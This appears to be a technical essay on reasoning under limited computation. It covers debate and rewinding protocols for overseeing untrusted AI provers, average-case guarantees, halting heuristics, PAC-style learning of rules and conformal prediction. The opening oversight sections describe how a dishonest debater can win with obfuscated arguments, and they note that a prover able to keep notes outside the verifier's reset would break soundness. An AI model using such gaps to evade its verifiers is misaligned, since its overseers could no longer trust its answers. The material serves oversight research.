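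A judge can often decide a debate after reading very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that if a circuit with s gates can answer a question, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a billion gates, the limit is about 33 bits. A PCP verifier reads fewer bits but accepts some risk of error, while this judge makes no errors as long as the honest debater plays well.

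### Why credences come back when nobody can find the flaw

Suppose N is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims it is prime. She splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test and finds N is composite, so he knows one of her ten subclaims is false, but he can't tell which one without factoring N. Alice doesn't know either, but she wins the debate if Bob picks the wrong interval. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

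In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges a claim directly. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob's probability was in the direction she named, and she loses if she named the wrong direction.

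If neither debater can do better than guess, Bob can give each of the ten subclaims a probability of 0.9 and still give probability 0 to all ten being true. This is possible because he assigns probabilities to combinations of answers, and every combination he considers possible has exactly one false subclaim. Alice will usually pick a true subclaim, for which 0.9 is off by only 0.1, so she gains little. Bob knows that there is an error but not where it is, and a yes-or-no answer about each subclaim couldn't express that.

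Bob's probabilities are credences, but no test of roughly Alice's complexity must be able to distinguish answers drawn at random from them from the true answers to the subclaims by more than a small margin, on average over the questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always meet this standard with a limited amount of computation beyond Alice's, though this extra computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. A dishonest Alice therefore can't gain much from obscure arguments.

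An honest Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend too much on any one subclaim. Suppose a conclusion holds if most of nine studies support it, and six do. At least two of the six would have to be wrong to overturn it, so if each is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion fails with probability at most 3ε. For a proof with nine steps, all of them necessary, the union bound gives 9ε. The factor, 3 or 9 here, is the argument's *stability parameter* ρ, and the number of debates needed for training grows roughly as ρ^d for debates d rounds deep. With ten rounds, ρ^d is about 59,000 for ρ = 3 and 3.5 billion for ρ = 9. Mathematical proofs usually have a large ρ, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer formally check the parts of an argument that are proofs.

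The final theorem gives an average-case guarantee. If training reaches a suitable equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε over questions drawn from a fixed distribution. Guaranteeing 95 per cent accuracy with ρ = 3 and ten rounds requires that Alice can answer every subclaim that could come up and that her arguments are stable. Each condition may fail for at most about one question in 18 million. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability. A July 2026 revision corrects it.

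### Returning to a single prover

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. A single prover can't always replace these two systems when a computation uses an oracle. For example, if the result depends on every one of a million human judgements, a verifier with a single prover has to check them all.

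Chen and colleagues therefore consider *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the judgements change. If the prover's result is false, more than that fraction of the judgements it reports must be wrong, so the verifier can check a random sample. For ε = 1 per cent, a sample of 1,375 misses all the wrong judgements with probability below one in a million, however many judgements the prover reports. The verifier must also check that the prover's result follows from the reported judgements. Some protocols for this are sound against any prover, while more efficient ones are sound only against provers that run in polynomial time.

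Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this more efficient by having the verifier save an AI system's state and restore it later. The prover computes a long encoded proof but doesn't send it. Each time the verifier wants a bit, it resets the prover to the moment when the encoding was finished and asks for that bit alone. The prover can't adapt its answer to the other questions, so the encoding works as if it had been written down in advance. The soundness error is at most 1/3 even against a prover with unlimited computing power, provided the prover can't store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't reset. Amplification can lower this error. In a test with a simple image classifier as the oracle and a soundness error of 2^−40, or about one in a trillion, the verifier typically consulted the oracle about 76 times. Computing the result directly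 took up to 67 million consultations.

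## Can the guarantee cover a distribution of questions instead of the coin tosses?

Coin tosses and untrusted provers can make decidable questions much easier, but neither gives a reasoner a bounded-error method for an undecidable class. An average-case guarantee is weaker because it limits errors across a distribution of questions, not on each question, so an undecidable class might have one if the difficult questions are rare enough.

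### Abstaining on rare questions or getting them wrong

Bogdanov and Trevisan's *Average-Case Complexity* (2008) pairs a class of questions with a probability distribution over the questions of each length n. An *errorless heuristic* with failure probability δ either answers correctly or outputs "?", and it outputs "?" with probability at most δ on a question drawn from the distribution. A *heuristic* with error probability δ can give wrong answers, but the probability of one is at most δ on a question drawn the same way.

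For random 200-digit numbers, trial division by the primes below 1,000 is an errorless heuristic with δ of about 0.08. A lazy test that always answers "composite" is a heuristic with δ of about 1/460. The lazy test has the smaller δ even though it ignores its input, so comparing the two figures directly is misleading. An errorless heuristic becomes a heuristic if it tosses a coin instead of answering "?", and its error probability is then at most δ/2. A heuristic can't in general be converted into an errorless one, because nothing marks which of its answers are wrong.

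Errorless heuristics also give a good definition of "usually fast", whereas expected running time gives a poor one. Suppose a method takes n² steps on every n-bit question except one, on which it takes 2^n. Its expected time on a random question is about n² + 1. A machine that needs the square of that many steps on each question has an expected time above 2^n because of that one question. Bogdanov and Trevisan let the reasoner choose δ and require an errorless heuristic that runs in time polynomial in n/δ. To get a method that always answers, the reasoner tries δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on until the heuristic gives an answer instead of "?".

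If the method also tosses coins, it can fail because of a difficult question or an unlucky toss. Bogdanov and Trevisan treat these causes separately. On every question, the probability of a wrong answer, taken over the coin tosses, must be at most 1/4. On all but a fraction δ of questions, the probability of "?" must also be below 1/4. Amplification can make failures from unlucky tosses as rare as the reasoner likes, but it does not change δ.

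### Most Turing machines fall off the tape

The *halting problem* is to decide whether a given program ever stops. It is undecidable, and many mathematical questions can be stated as instances of it. For example, a program that searches for a proof of a sentence in Peano arithmetic halts exactly when such a proof exists.

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) nevertheless gives a fast errorless heuristic whose failure probability tends to zero as programs get larger. Each program is a table for a Turing machine with n states. For each state and each symbol under the head (0 or 1), the table gives the next state (possibly a special halt state), the symbol to write, and whether to move left or right. The machine starts at the left end of a tape that extends endlessly to the right. If the head moves left from the first cell, it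 falls off and the computation ends, which does not count as halting.

The method runs the program for up to n steps. If the machine halts or falls off before it returns to an earlier state, the method reports the result, and otherwise it answers "?". The proof that it rarely abstains has three steps:

1. For any fixed number of steps k, a random table with enough states almost never sends the machine back to an earlier state within k steps.
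2. Until the machine repeats a state, every step uses a fresh entry of the random table, so the head is equally likely to move left or right.
3. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk of this kind eventually steps off the left end with probability 1.

The failure probability falls slowly as the number of states grows, from roughly 15 per cent for 1,000 states to roughly 3 per cent for a million, according to standard estimates for random walks and for repeated states.

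*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls problems like this one "almost decidable" because one can confine their undecidable part to a negligible share of the cases. But Hamkins and Miasnikov also prove that nearly all random programs fall off the tape before doing anything else. Always answering "never halts" is therefore also right almost every time, just as always answering "composite" is for random numbers. We can learn little from their theorem about programs that anyone would want to run.

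The result also depends on the tape having an end. The proof fails for the tape used in many textbooks, which is endless in both directions. One can still answer "never halts" for programs whose table never mentions the halt state, and their share tends to 1/e², or about 13.5 per cent. Hamkins and Miasnikov asked whether any method can settle more than half of the cases on such machines. They call the result's sensitivity to the choice of machine unsatisfactory, and give a more extreme example in which texts with syntax errors count as C++ programs that do nothing, so almost every C++ program does nothing.

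### When the programming language wastes no space

To get results that don't depend on such accidents, we have to exclude languages in which most programs are padding or nonsense. Lynch (1974), in *Approximations to the halting problem*, excluded them with a condition from the theory of data compression. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, weakened the condition and simplified the proofs. They call a language *optimal* if, for every other language, there is a constant c such that any output of an n-bit program in the other language is also the output of some program of at most n + c bits in this one.

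In an optimal language, the failure rate of a method cannot tend to zero. For every method there is a fraction above zero such that, at all large enough n, the method gives a wrong answer or none on more than that fraction of the programs of up to n bits. The proof treats programs as descriptions of what they print:

1. Let H be the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. Anyone who knows n and H can run all these programs side by side until H of them have halted, and then write down a string that none of them printed.
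2. That string has no description of n bits or fewer. H therefore can't have a description much shorter than n bits, even for someone who knows n.
3. Suppose a method fails on at most one program in 2^d. Wait until it has answered all but that share, and count its "halts" answers. The count differs from H by at most about 2^(n−d), so one can correct it with about n − d extra bits.
4. Apart from a few bits to specify d and the method, this describes H in n − d bits. By step 2, d can't exceed some constant.

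Bienvenu and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to methods that toss coins. In *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems*, Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler (2005) studied a real programming language with an eight-letter alphabet. They showed that every algorithm errs, at infinitely many program lengths, on at least a constant fraction of the language's syntactically correct programs.

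The argument also rules out using the share of programs up to n bits long that halt as the credence that a random one halts. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that this share has no limit as n grows, and that any computable sequence of estimates is off by at least a fixed amount for all large n. The reasoner can't estimate the share by sampling either, because it has no way to check whether a sampled program halts.

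For any ε above zero, there is a method that, at infinitely many program lengths, fails on at most about a fraction ε of the programs of that length. The method contains a number close to the highest value that the share of halting programs keeps returning to as programs get longer. The proof gives no way to find that number, so, as with the digit of pi, we know a good method exists but can't tell which one it is.

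The answer depends heavily on whether the method is allowed to be wrong. For each string x, there is a program that searches for a description of x less than half as long as x and halts if it finds one. There are fewer than 2^500 descriptions shorter than 500 bits, so fewer than one in 10^150 of the programs for 1,000-bit strings halt. A heuristic that always answers "never halts" is therefore almost always right about them.

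An errorless method, by contrast, can answer "never halts" for only finitely many strings x in total. If it did so for infinitely many, a short program could run the method until it gave this answer for some string longer than 2N bits, and then print that string. For large N, the program would be far shorter than N bits, which contradicts the answer. Searching for proofs in Peano arithmetic is errorless, provided that its theorems are true, so it must answer "?" to nearly all of these questions, although "never halts" is nearly always right.

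In languages that satisfy a stronger version of optimality, translations of these programs make up at least a fixed share of all programs. Every errorless method then abstains on at least that share.

### Giving up after a fixed time

A simple heuristic is to run the program for T steps and answer "never halts" if it is still running. Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, show how to compute a T for which, in their model, such a program eventually halts with probability below 2^−k. This does not contradict the limit on failure rates, because they draw a running time at random as well as a program, and they postulate the distribution of that time.

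The proof only bounds the probability that the randomly drawn time is later than T. With one proposed distribution, T is k plus a constant that depends on the machine, regardless of the program's length. On a machine with a small constant, a couple of dozen steps would give an error of one in a million. This figure doesn't limit how many of the programs still running will eventually halt.

Bienvenu and colleagues calculated how long one must wait when the probabilities are over programs alone. Waiting until at most about one program in 2^k is still running but will eventually halt takes roughly as long as the longest running time of any halting program of k bits. This time grows faster than any computable function of k, so no formula for T can work.

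Calude and Stay also show that an N-bit program that has run for more than about 2^(2N) steps can halt only at times that are rare among all later times. This is unsurprising, since there are only 2^N such programs and each halts at most once. They suggest that such a wait could provide evidence for open conjectures, but explain why it is impractical. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture takes 3,484 bits on one natural machine, so the wait would exceed 2^6968 steps. Redesigning the machine so that a single bit starts the search would shorten the wait, but would give no new information about the conjecture.

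A time limit can show with certainty which programs halt if someone proves that it is long enough. In *Computing a Glimpse of Randomness* (2002), Calude, Dinneen and Shu ran every program of up to 84 bits on a particular machine for up to 100 instructions, then proved that all the programs still running would run forever. The error rate is zero, but only for that finite list of programs.

### Why a neutral distribution doesn't help

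A reasoner that doesn't know where its questions come from may want a distribution that favours no particular source. The usual candidate is the *universal distribution*. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. The universal distribution gives x a probability of 2^−K(x), with a small adjustment so that the probabilities sum to 1. Strings that short programs can print are therefore much more probable than other strings of the same length.

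*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that the distribution is called "universal" because, for any computable distribution f, f(x) is at most 2^c times the universal probability of x, where c is roughly the length of the shortest program for f. A method with error rate ε under the universal distribution therefore has error rate at most 2^c · ε under f. If c is 20, an error rate of one in a billion becomes at most about one in a thousand. Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe the universal distribution as a prior that accounts for maximal ignorance.

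But Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved in 1992 that, under this distribution, an algorithm's average running time equals its worst-case running time up to a constant factor. The phrase "the n-bit question on which this algorithm takes longest" is a short description of that question, so the question has a substantial share of the probability among n-bit questions, and its running time dominates the average.

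Bogdanov and Trevisan present the theorem in terms of errors. Suppose a polynomial-time method for a decidable class has an error rate of at most 1/n³ on n-bit questions drawn from the universal distribution. If it errs on any n-bit question, a short program can find the first such question by comparing the method's answers with those of a slow but correct procedure. Only the number n varies in this program, and it takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits to write down. That question alone therefore has a probability of at least a constant divided by n · (log₂ n)². For large n this exceeds 1/n³, so the method can't err on any n-bit question. It therefore errs on at most finitely many questions, which can be corrected with a list of their answers.

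For satisfiability, such a method would prove that P = NP. A reasoner therefore gains nothing by replacing a worst-case guarantee with an average-case one unless it knows something specific about where its questions come from.

The universal distribution isn't completely neutral either, because K(x) depends on the programming language. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves that switching between optimal languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. But a constant of 20 bits can change a string's probability by a factor of a million. No algorithm can compute the distribution exactly, so nobody can use it to generate test questions.

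Complexity theorists therefore usually consider only *samplable* distributions, which a polynomial-time program with coin tosses can generate. According to *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022), a class that is easy on average for every samplable distribution can still contain hard questions. The shortest description of such a question gets much longer if the program that prints it has to run quickly, so samplable distributions rarely produce one.

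### From most matrices to every matrix

For some problems, a reasoner can turn an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one by asking random questions in place of the original. The standard example is the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers, or *matrix*. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. No one knows an efficient way to compute permanents, and *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) notes that computing them is at least as hard as anything in NP. It credits the following method to Richard Lipton, who proposed it in 1989 to check programs that are right about most inputs.

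Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and do all arithmetic modulo 7. The permanent is 1 · 4 + 2 · 3 = 10, which is 3 modulo 7. A reasoner who can't compute it directly proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a random matrix B, say with rows (2, 1) and (5, 3).
2. It asks the average-case method for the permanents of A + B, A + 2B and A + 3B. The correct answers are 3, 4 and 6.
3. The permanent of A + tB is a polynomial in t of degree at most 2, so three values determine it. Here it is 4t² + 3t + 3.
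4. At t = 0 the matrix is A itself, and the polynomial's value is 3.

For an n-by-n matrix the degree is at most n, so the reasoner needs n + 1 queries. *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (2020) points out that the number system must have at least n + 2 elements to provide n + 1 non-zero values of t.

The guarantee works because, for any A and any non-zero t, the matrix A + tB is uniformly random when B is. If the method errs on a fraction δ of all matrices, each query therefore gets a wrong answer with probability at most δ. By the union bound, the final answer is wrong with probability at most

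(n + 1) · δ.

For n = 10 and δ = 1 per cent, this is 11 per cent. The probability is now over the reasoner's choice of B, so the bound holds for every matrix A, even one an adversary picked. Amplification again reduces the error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote over 46 independent choices of B brings it below one in a million.

For n = 100 and the same δ, the bound is 101 per cent, which is useless. *Contracting projected entangled pair states is average-case hard* (2018) gives a version of Lipton's theorem with a better procedure, which needs only a method that is right about slightly more than three quarters of random matrices. The reasoner queries many more than n + 1 points. On average, less than a quarter of the answers are wrong, so with probability above one half, fewer than half are wrong. In that case, an error-correcting algorithm can recover the polynomial, and repeating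 the procedure makes the result reliable.

Permanents are therefore about as hard to compute on average as in the worst case. *Quantum Supremacy and the Complexity of Random Circuit Sampling* (2018) concludes that computing them for random matrices is as hard as exact counting problems, such as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula.

The argument needs exact answers. With real numbers and the query points 1 to 101, interpolation multiplies some of the answers, along with any rounding errors in them, by more than 10^29. In *The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics*, Aaronson and Arkhipov (2010) argue that the usual interpolation method can't work for approximate values if a conjecture about the size of random permanents is true.

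Nobody has found a similar conversion for satisfiability. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that a conversion in which the reasoner fixes all its queries in advance, as it does for the permanent, would imply something most complexity theorists believe is false. Satisfiability may therefore be easy for every samplable source and still hard in the worst case.

In 2021 Shuichi Hirahara proved a partial result for the *polynomial hierarchy*, which extends NP to statements with a fixed number of alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses. If all its questions are easy on average when drawn from samplable sources, a randomised algorithm can answer every one of them in 2^(n/log n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. This is faster than 2^n steps but much slower than polynomial time.

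Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* that reaching polynomial time is equivalent to improving a method for estimating how far a fast program can compress a string. They also showed that no proof of this improvement can remain valid when all machines can consult the same arbitrary oracle.

### Is the distribution a prior under another name?

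A Bayesian could object that average-case guarantees contain a prior. The analyst picks a distribution D over questions, and the error rate δ is then just the credence that the method will be wrong about the next question. Vitányi and Li call the universal distribution a prior.

The reply is that D describes the source of the questions. If a program generates odd 200-digit numbers with fair coins, the uniform distribution over those numbers is a fact about the program. People who disagree about other things can still check it by reading the code or examining the output. Bogdanov and Trevisan mention the argument that any distribution occurring in nature should be samplable. That argument also treats D as the output of some process in the world.

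D also differs from a credence in a sentence, because it leaves the truth of each sentence fixed and makes only the choice of sentence random. A logically omniscient observer would have no doubt whether N is prime, but would still agree that the lazy test errs on about one in 460 random 200-digit numbers.

This reply works for a key generator but not for every use of distributions. No process draws a program's running time from the distribution that Calude and Stay postulate, so that distribution amounts to a prior. Programmers don't fill in Turing machine tables at random either. Someone who uses Hamkins and Miasnikov's theorem to predict whether a colleague's program will halt is making an assumption about the colleague that the theorem doesn't support.

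Suppose the questions come from a source other than D. If that source never produces any question more than c times as often as D does, the error rate is at most c · δ. A source that draws only from the 200-digit primes produces each of them about 460 times as often as the uniform distribution does. The lazy test's bound then rises from 1/460 to 1, and the test is wrong every time. OpenSSL's primality test failed for the same kind of reason, since its number of rounds was suitable only for random inputs.

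Even if D is correct, the reasoner needs another step to get from the error rate to a credence about one answer. A source might draw N uniformly from all 200-digit numbers, but the reasoner can see that N ends in 7. About one in 184 of the numbers ending in 7 is prime, so the lazy test's error rate on them is 2.5 times its rate on all 200-digit numbers. The reasoner has to decide which features of the question to take into account, and a theorem about D doesn't determine which ones.

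The objection applies much less to errorless heuristics. When trial division finds a factor of N, N is composite wherever it came from. A wrong choice of D can only make the reasoner misjudge how often it will have to answer "?", and it will notice if that happens more often than it expected. If the heuristic may be wrong, the reasoner can't detect the mistake from the answers alone.

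## Can a reasoner learn its error rate from experience?

An average-case guarantee depends on the distribution D that the questions come from, and often nobody knows D. A reasoner can still test its method on questions from the source, provided it can find out the right answers to them. Suppose it draws m questions independently, answers each with a fast method, and then settles each with a slow but reliable one. Hoeffding's inequality gives the sample size, as it does for estimating a fraction. The method's error rate on D exceeds its share of errors in the sample by γ or more with probability at most δ if

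m = ln(1/δ) / (2γ²).

For a margin γ of 0.05 and a δ of 1 per cent, the reasoner needs about 921 questions. D doesn't appear in the formula, so the same number is enough for every source.

The resulting guarantee contains two probabilities. The error rate is the probability of a mistake on a future question, and δ is the probability that the sample was misleading. Leslie Valiant's theory of learning from examples has the same structure, which is why computer scientists call it *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. A perfect record allows a stronger conclusion. A method that errs on 0.5 per cent of questions has less than a 1 per cent chance of answering 921 without a mistake, so a reasoner that makes no mistakes on 921 questions can conclude with 99 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 0.5 per cent.

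### Rules that hold in most situations

Valiant also applied this idea to logical rules, in work he called robust logics. *AI Reasoning Systems* (2018) summarises his setting, in which a program learns rules from "scenes" that list which relations hold among some objects. Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, uses the definition of truth that goes with such rules. Let D be a distribution over situations, each of which makes every atomic sentence true or false. A formula is *(1 − ε)-valid* if it is true with probability at least 1 − ε in a situation drawn from D.

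If the situations are random 200-digit numbers, "the number is composite" is (1 − ε)-valid for an ε of about 1/460. But "the digit of pi at position 10^100 is a 7" has the same truth value in every situation, so its validity in PAC semantics is either 0 or 1.

Ordinary deduction still works with imperfect rules, but the errors add up. By the union bound, a conclusion that follows from five premises, each 0.99-valid, is at least 0.95-valid. Juba proves that one can't improve on this bound without knowing more about D. If none of the premises follows from the others, their exceptions might never overlap. In that case, at least one premise fails in 5 per cent of situations, so the conclusion that all five are true holds in only 95 per cent.

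His main result concerns situations that the reasoner sees only in part. In his example, a visitor to an aviary knows that the birds fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time she notices that most of the birds don't eat fish. She can conclude that most of them fly, although she has seen none of them fly and didn't know beforehand how many were penguins.

To test a query such as "this bird flies", the algorithm proceeds as follows:

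1. It draws m partial examples, each of which gives the truth values of some atomic sentences and hides the rest.
2. For each example, it puts the visible values into the query and the background rules, and simplifies them.
3. It searches for a proof of the simplified query, using only proofs of a restricted kind that a fast program can find.
4. It accepts the query if the search fails on at most a share ε of the examples.

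With ε = 0.1, a margin of 0.05 and 921 examples, the algorithm has two guarantees, each with 99 per cent confidence. It rejects the query if the background rules imply it in less than 85 per cent of situations. It accepts the query if a proof of the restricted kind derives it from the background rules and some further formulas that are visibly true together in at least 95 per cent of the partial examples. If a query meets neither condition, the algorithm may accept or reject it.

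The algorithm uses those further formulas without ever finding them or writing them down. In the aviary, the missing premise is "this bird doesn't eat fish", and the algorithm uses it wherever an example shows it to be true. This avoids the hard problem of learning an explicit rule that fits most but not all of the examples. The algorithm still needs some examples, because without any, a reasoner that doesn't know D can certify a query only by showing that it is true in every possible situation. *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (2019) extends the approach to statements about objects and their relations, and *Learning Implicitly with Noisy Data in Linear Arithmetic* (2020) extends it to linear inequalities.

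Testing approximate rules on examples is much easier than working out what follows from them in general. *Computabilities of Validity and Satisfiability in Probability Logics* (Yang, 2014) studies a logic by Sebastiaan Terwijn and Rutger Kuyper in which "for all x" means "for at least a share 1 − ε of the x", while "there is an x" keeps its usual meaning. "All x are F" and "some x is not F" can then both be true. A program can learn from examples, in time polynomial in 1/ε, whether a sentence or its negation holds in a given model. But if the language is rich enough and ε is a fraction strictly between 0 and 1, no program can list all the sentences that hold in every model. In ordinary first-order logic, a program can list all such sentences by searching through all proofs.

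### How one accurate rule can produce a million errors

A low error rate per situation doesn't limit how many false conclusions a reasoner draws within one situation. *PAC-Reasoning in Relational Domains* (Kuželka, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example in which exactly one of a million objects is rare. The rule "if X is rare, then Y is rare" fails only for pairs that include the rare object, so it holds for 99.9998 per cent of pairs. A reasoner who knows which object is rare and applies the rule will conclude that the other 999,999 are rare too.

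They therefore restrict what the reasoner may infer. Under *k-entailment*, a conclusion must follow from facts about at most k objects. Let n be the number of objects, and Q the share of k-object groups in which the rules hold. The number of false conclusions about a given relation between a objects is then at most

(1 − Q) · n^k · k^a.

This restriction stops long chains of errors. If the rule passes rarity only from each object to the next one in a line, ordinary deduction still makes 999,999 errors, but k-entailment makes at most k − 1. It doesn't help with the original rule, which needs only two objects at a time. The bound there is 4 million, more than the number of objects.

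Kuželka and colleagues also consider voting, where a conclusion needs support from at least v · n^(k−a) groups, for some share v. This divides the bound on false conclusions by v · n^(k−a). With v = 0.01, a conclusion about one object needs support from 10,000 pairs, and at most 400 of the million possible conclusions can be false. In the example, voting removes every false conclusion, because each is supported by only one pair.

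These figures assume that the reasoner knows how accurate the rule is on the objects in question, but usually it has to estimate this from other objects. Suppose it measures 99.9998 per cent accuracy on a random sample of a million objects, then applies the rule to another random million. At 99 per cent confidence, the paper's theorem adds 0.0033 to the rule's failure rate to allow for sampling error. That is over a thousand times the measured failure rate, and it raises the bound from 400 false conclusions to about 651,000. To bring the bound down to 13,000, the reasoner has to require half a million supporting pairs for each conclusion.

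### Learning when to answer "?"

A reasoner that requires more support before answering will abstain more often, so it has to decide how many abstentions it would accept to avoid a mistake. One approach is to minimize the *Chow loss*, which *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) describes as the number of mistakes plus c times the number of abstentions. With c = 0.1, a reasoner should answer only if its credence in its best answer is at least 0.9. It can apply this rule only if it already has a credence.

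*Knows what it knows* learning, or KWIK, requires no credences. The learner must never give a wrong answer, and it is judged by how often it says "?". *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) notes that KWIK is the pricing approach with an infinite penalty for mistakes. In the simplest version, the learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and finds out the right answer after each "?". It answers only when all the rules that fit the answers so far agree. Each abstention eliminates at least one rule, so the learner can abstain only finitely many times.

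A learner that answers only when it is certain may abstain for a very long time. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) considers questions that are n bits long, exactly one of which has the answer "yes". Such a learner may have to see 2^n − 1 answers before it stops abstaining, whereas a learner that says "no" until it has seen the "yes" makes at most one mistake.

Allowing even a few mistakes saves a great many abstentions. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) cites an algorithm by Sayedi and colleagues that makes at most k mistakes and at most (k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions, where |H| is the number of candidate rules. For a million rules, this gives:

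| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |

A learner that never abstains and always goes with the majority of the remaining rules makes at most 19 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules.

All of these bounds fail if the correct rule isn't on the list. For provability in Peano arithmetic, no list of programs that always halt can contain the correct rule. The learner also needs to find out the right answers, and in the setting of *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, it sees them only when it abstains. A mathematician is in a similar position if she either trusts a quick guess and moves on, or says "I don't know" and does the long calculation. She learns how good her guesses are only when she does the calculation.

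### Sets of answers with a stated miss rate

For a question with many possible answers, a reasoner can give a set of answers instead of a single answer or "?". *Conformal prediction* is a method for choosing the set so that it misses the right answer with a stated probability α.

Suppose the question is how long the largest prime factor of a 60-digit number is. Computers can factor such numbers, but guessing is much faster, and a reasonable guess is 62 per cent of the number's length, or about 37 digits. To turn this guess into a set with a miss rate of 10 per cent, the reasoner does the following:

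1. It factors 999 random 60-digit numbers, the reference questions, and records how far off the guess was for each. It measures length by logarithms, so that ties are negligible.
2. It sorts the 999 errors and takes the 900th smallest. By standard estimates this is about 19 digits.
3. For each new number, it answers "between 18 and 56 digits".

If the new number comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the errors, so it is among the 900 smallest with probability 90 per cent. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the general result that, for n reference questions, the set contains the right answer with probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). This holds however bad the guess is, but a worse guess produces a wider set.

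*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) specifies in its proof that the probability covers the draw of both the reference questions and the new one. Once the reasoner has its 999 numbers, its miss rate on future numbers is fixed, but may differ from 10 per cent. A bound in Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, implies that the average difference is at most 1.7 percentage points.

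The ranking argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the 1,000 numbers is equally probable. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but mathematical questions taken in order of difficulty are not. This requirement is a serious problem for a reasoner with limited computing power, because its reference questions must be ones it can settle, and these tend to be easier than the ones it needs help with.

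For a 200-digit number, the guess is 124 digits. If the reasoner keeps its margin of 19 digits, it will answer "between 105 and 143 digits" and be right only about 31 per cent of the time. It could have avoided this by recording each error as a share of the number's length, because these shares have nearly the same distribution at 60 and at 200 digits. But that similarity is a fact of number theory, which the reasoner couldn't have learned from 999 numbers of the same length.

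Researchers have also used conformal prediction to remove doubtful claims from language models' solutions to mathematical problems. A program splits the solution into separate claims, gives each a risk score, and keeps those below a threshold set on reference problems. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) includes a problem about points on a line. The model correctly finds p = 8, but then solves −3/2 = (q + 5)/11 as q = −16.5 instead of −21.5, so its value for p + q is wrong. A filter that judges each claim separately may keep a claim but remove the ones that justify it. The paper's method therefore keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims that support it. If the new problem is exchangeable with the reference problems, what remains is sound with probability at least 1 − α. A filter that removes everything also meets this guarantee, so it also matters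 how much of the solution is left.

### A guarantee for questions in any order

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid assuming exchangeability by adjusting the sets after every question. Their method keeps a working miss rate *a*, which starts at the target α. Lowering *a* widens the sets. After each question, the reasoner learns whether its set contained the right answer. If it did, *a* goes up by ηα, and if it didn't, *a* goes down by η(1 − α), where η is a small step size. With α = 0.1, nine hits raise *a* by as much as one miss lowers it.

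The proof of the guarantee is short:

1. If a falls below 0, the method outputs the set of all possible answers. This can't miss, so a goes up again.
2. If a rises above 1, the method outputs the empty set. This must miss, so a comes down again. Therefore a always stays between −η and 1 + η.
3. After T questions, a has changed by η times the difference between αT and the number of misses. Since a can't have moved far, the number of misses must be close to αT.

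In their experiments, Gibbs and Candès used η = 0.005. With α = 0.1, the number of misses after T questions then differs from T/10 by at most 181, whatever the questions and whoever chose them. This long-run guarantee takes effect slowly. After 1,000 questions, the share of misses could still be anywhere from 0 to 28 per cent, and it is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the 10 per cent target only after 18,100 questions.

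They tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, sets with a fixed working miss rate missed far too often in the financial crisis of 2008, while the adaptive method's miss rate over two-year windows stayed near 10 per cent, varying about as much as chance alone would produce. If a reasoner moved on from 60-digit numbers to longer ones, a run of misses would likewise widen its sets until they covered the right answers often enough.

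But it could do this only for numbers it eventually factors, because the reasoner must learn whether each set missed the true answer. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) weakens this requirement, with a long-run guarantee against an adversary that holds when the learner receives only part of the feedback. But the reasoner would receive no feedback on digits of pi at positions around 10^100.

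### Meeting the guarantee without knowing anything

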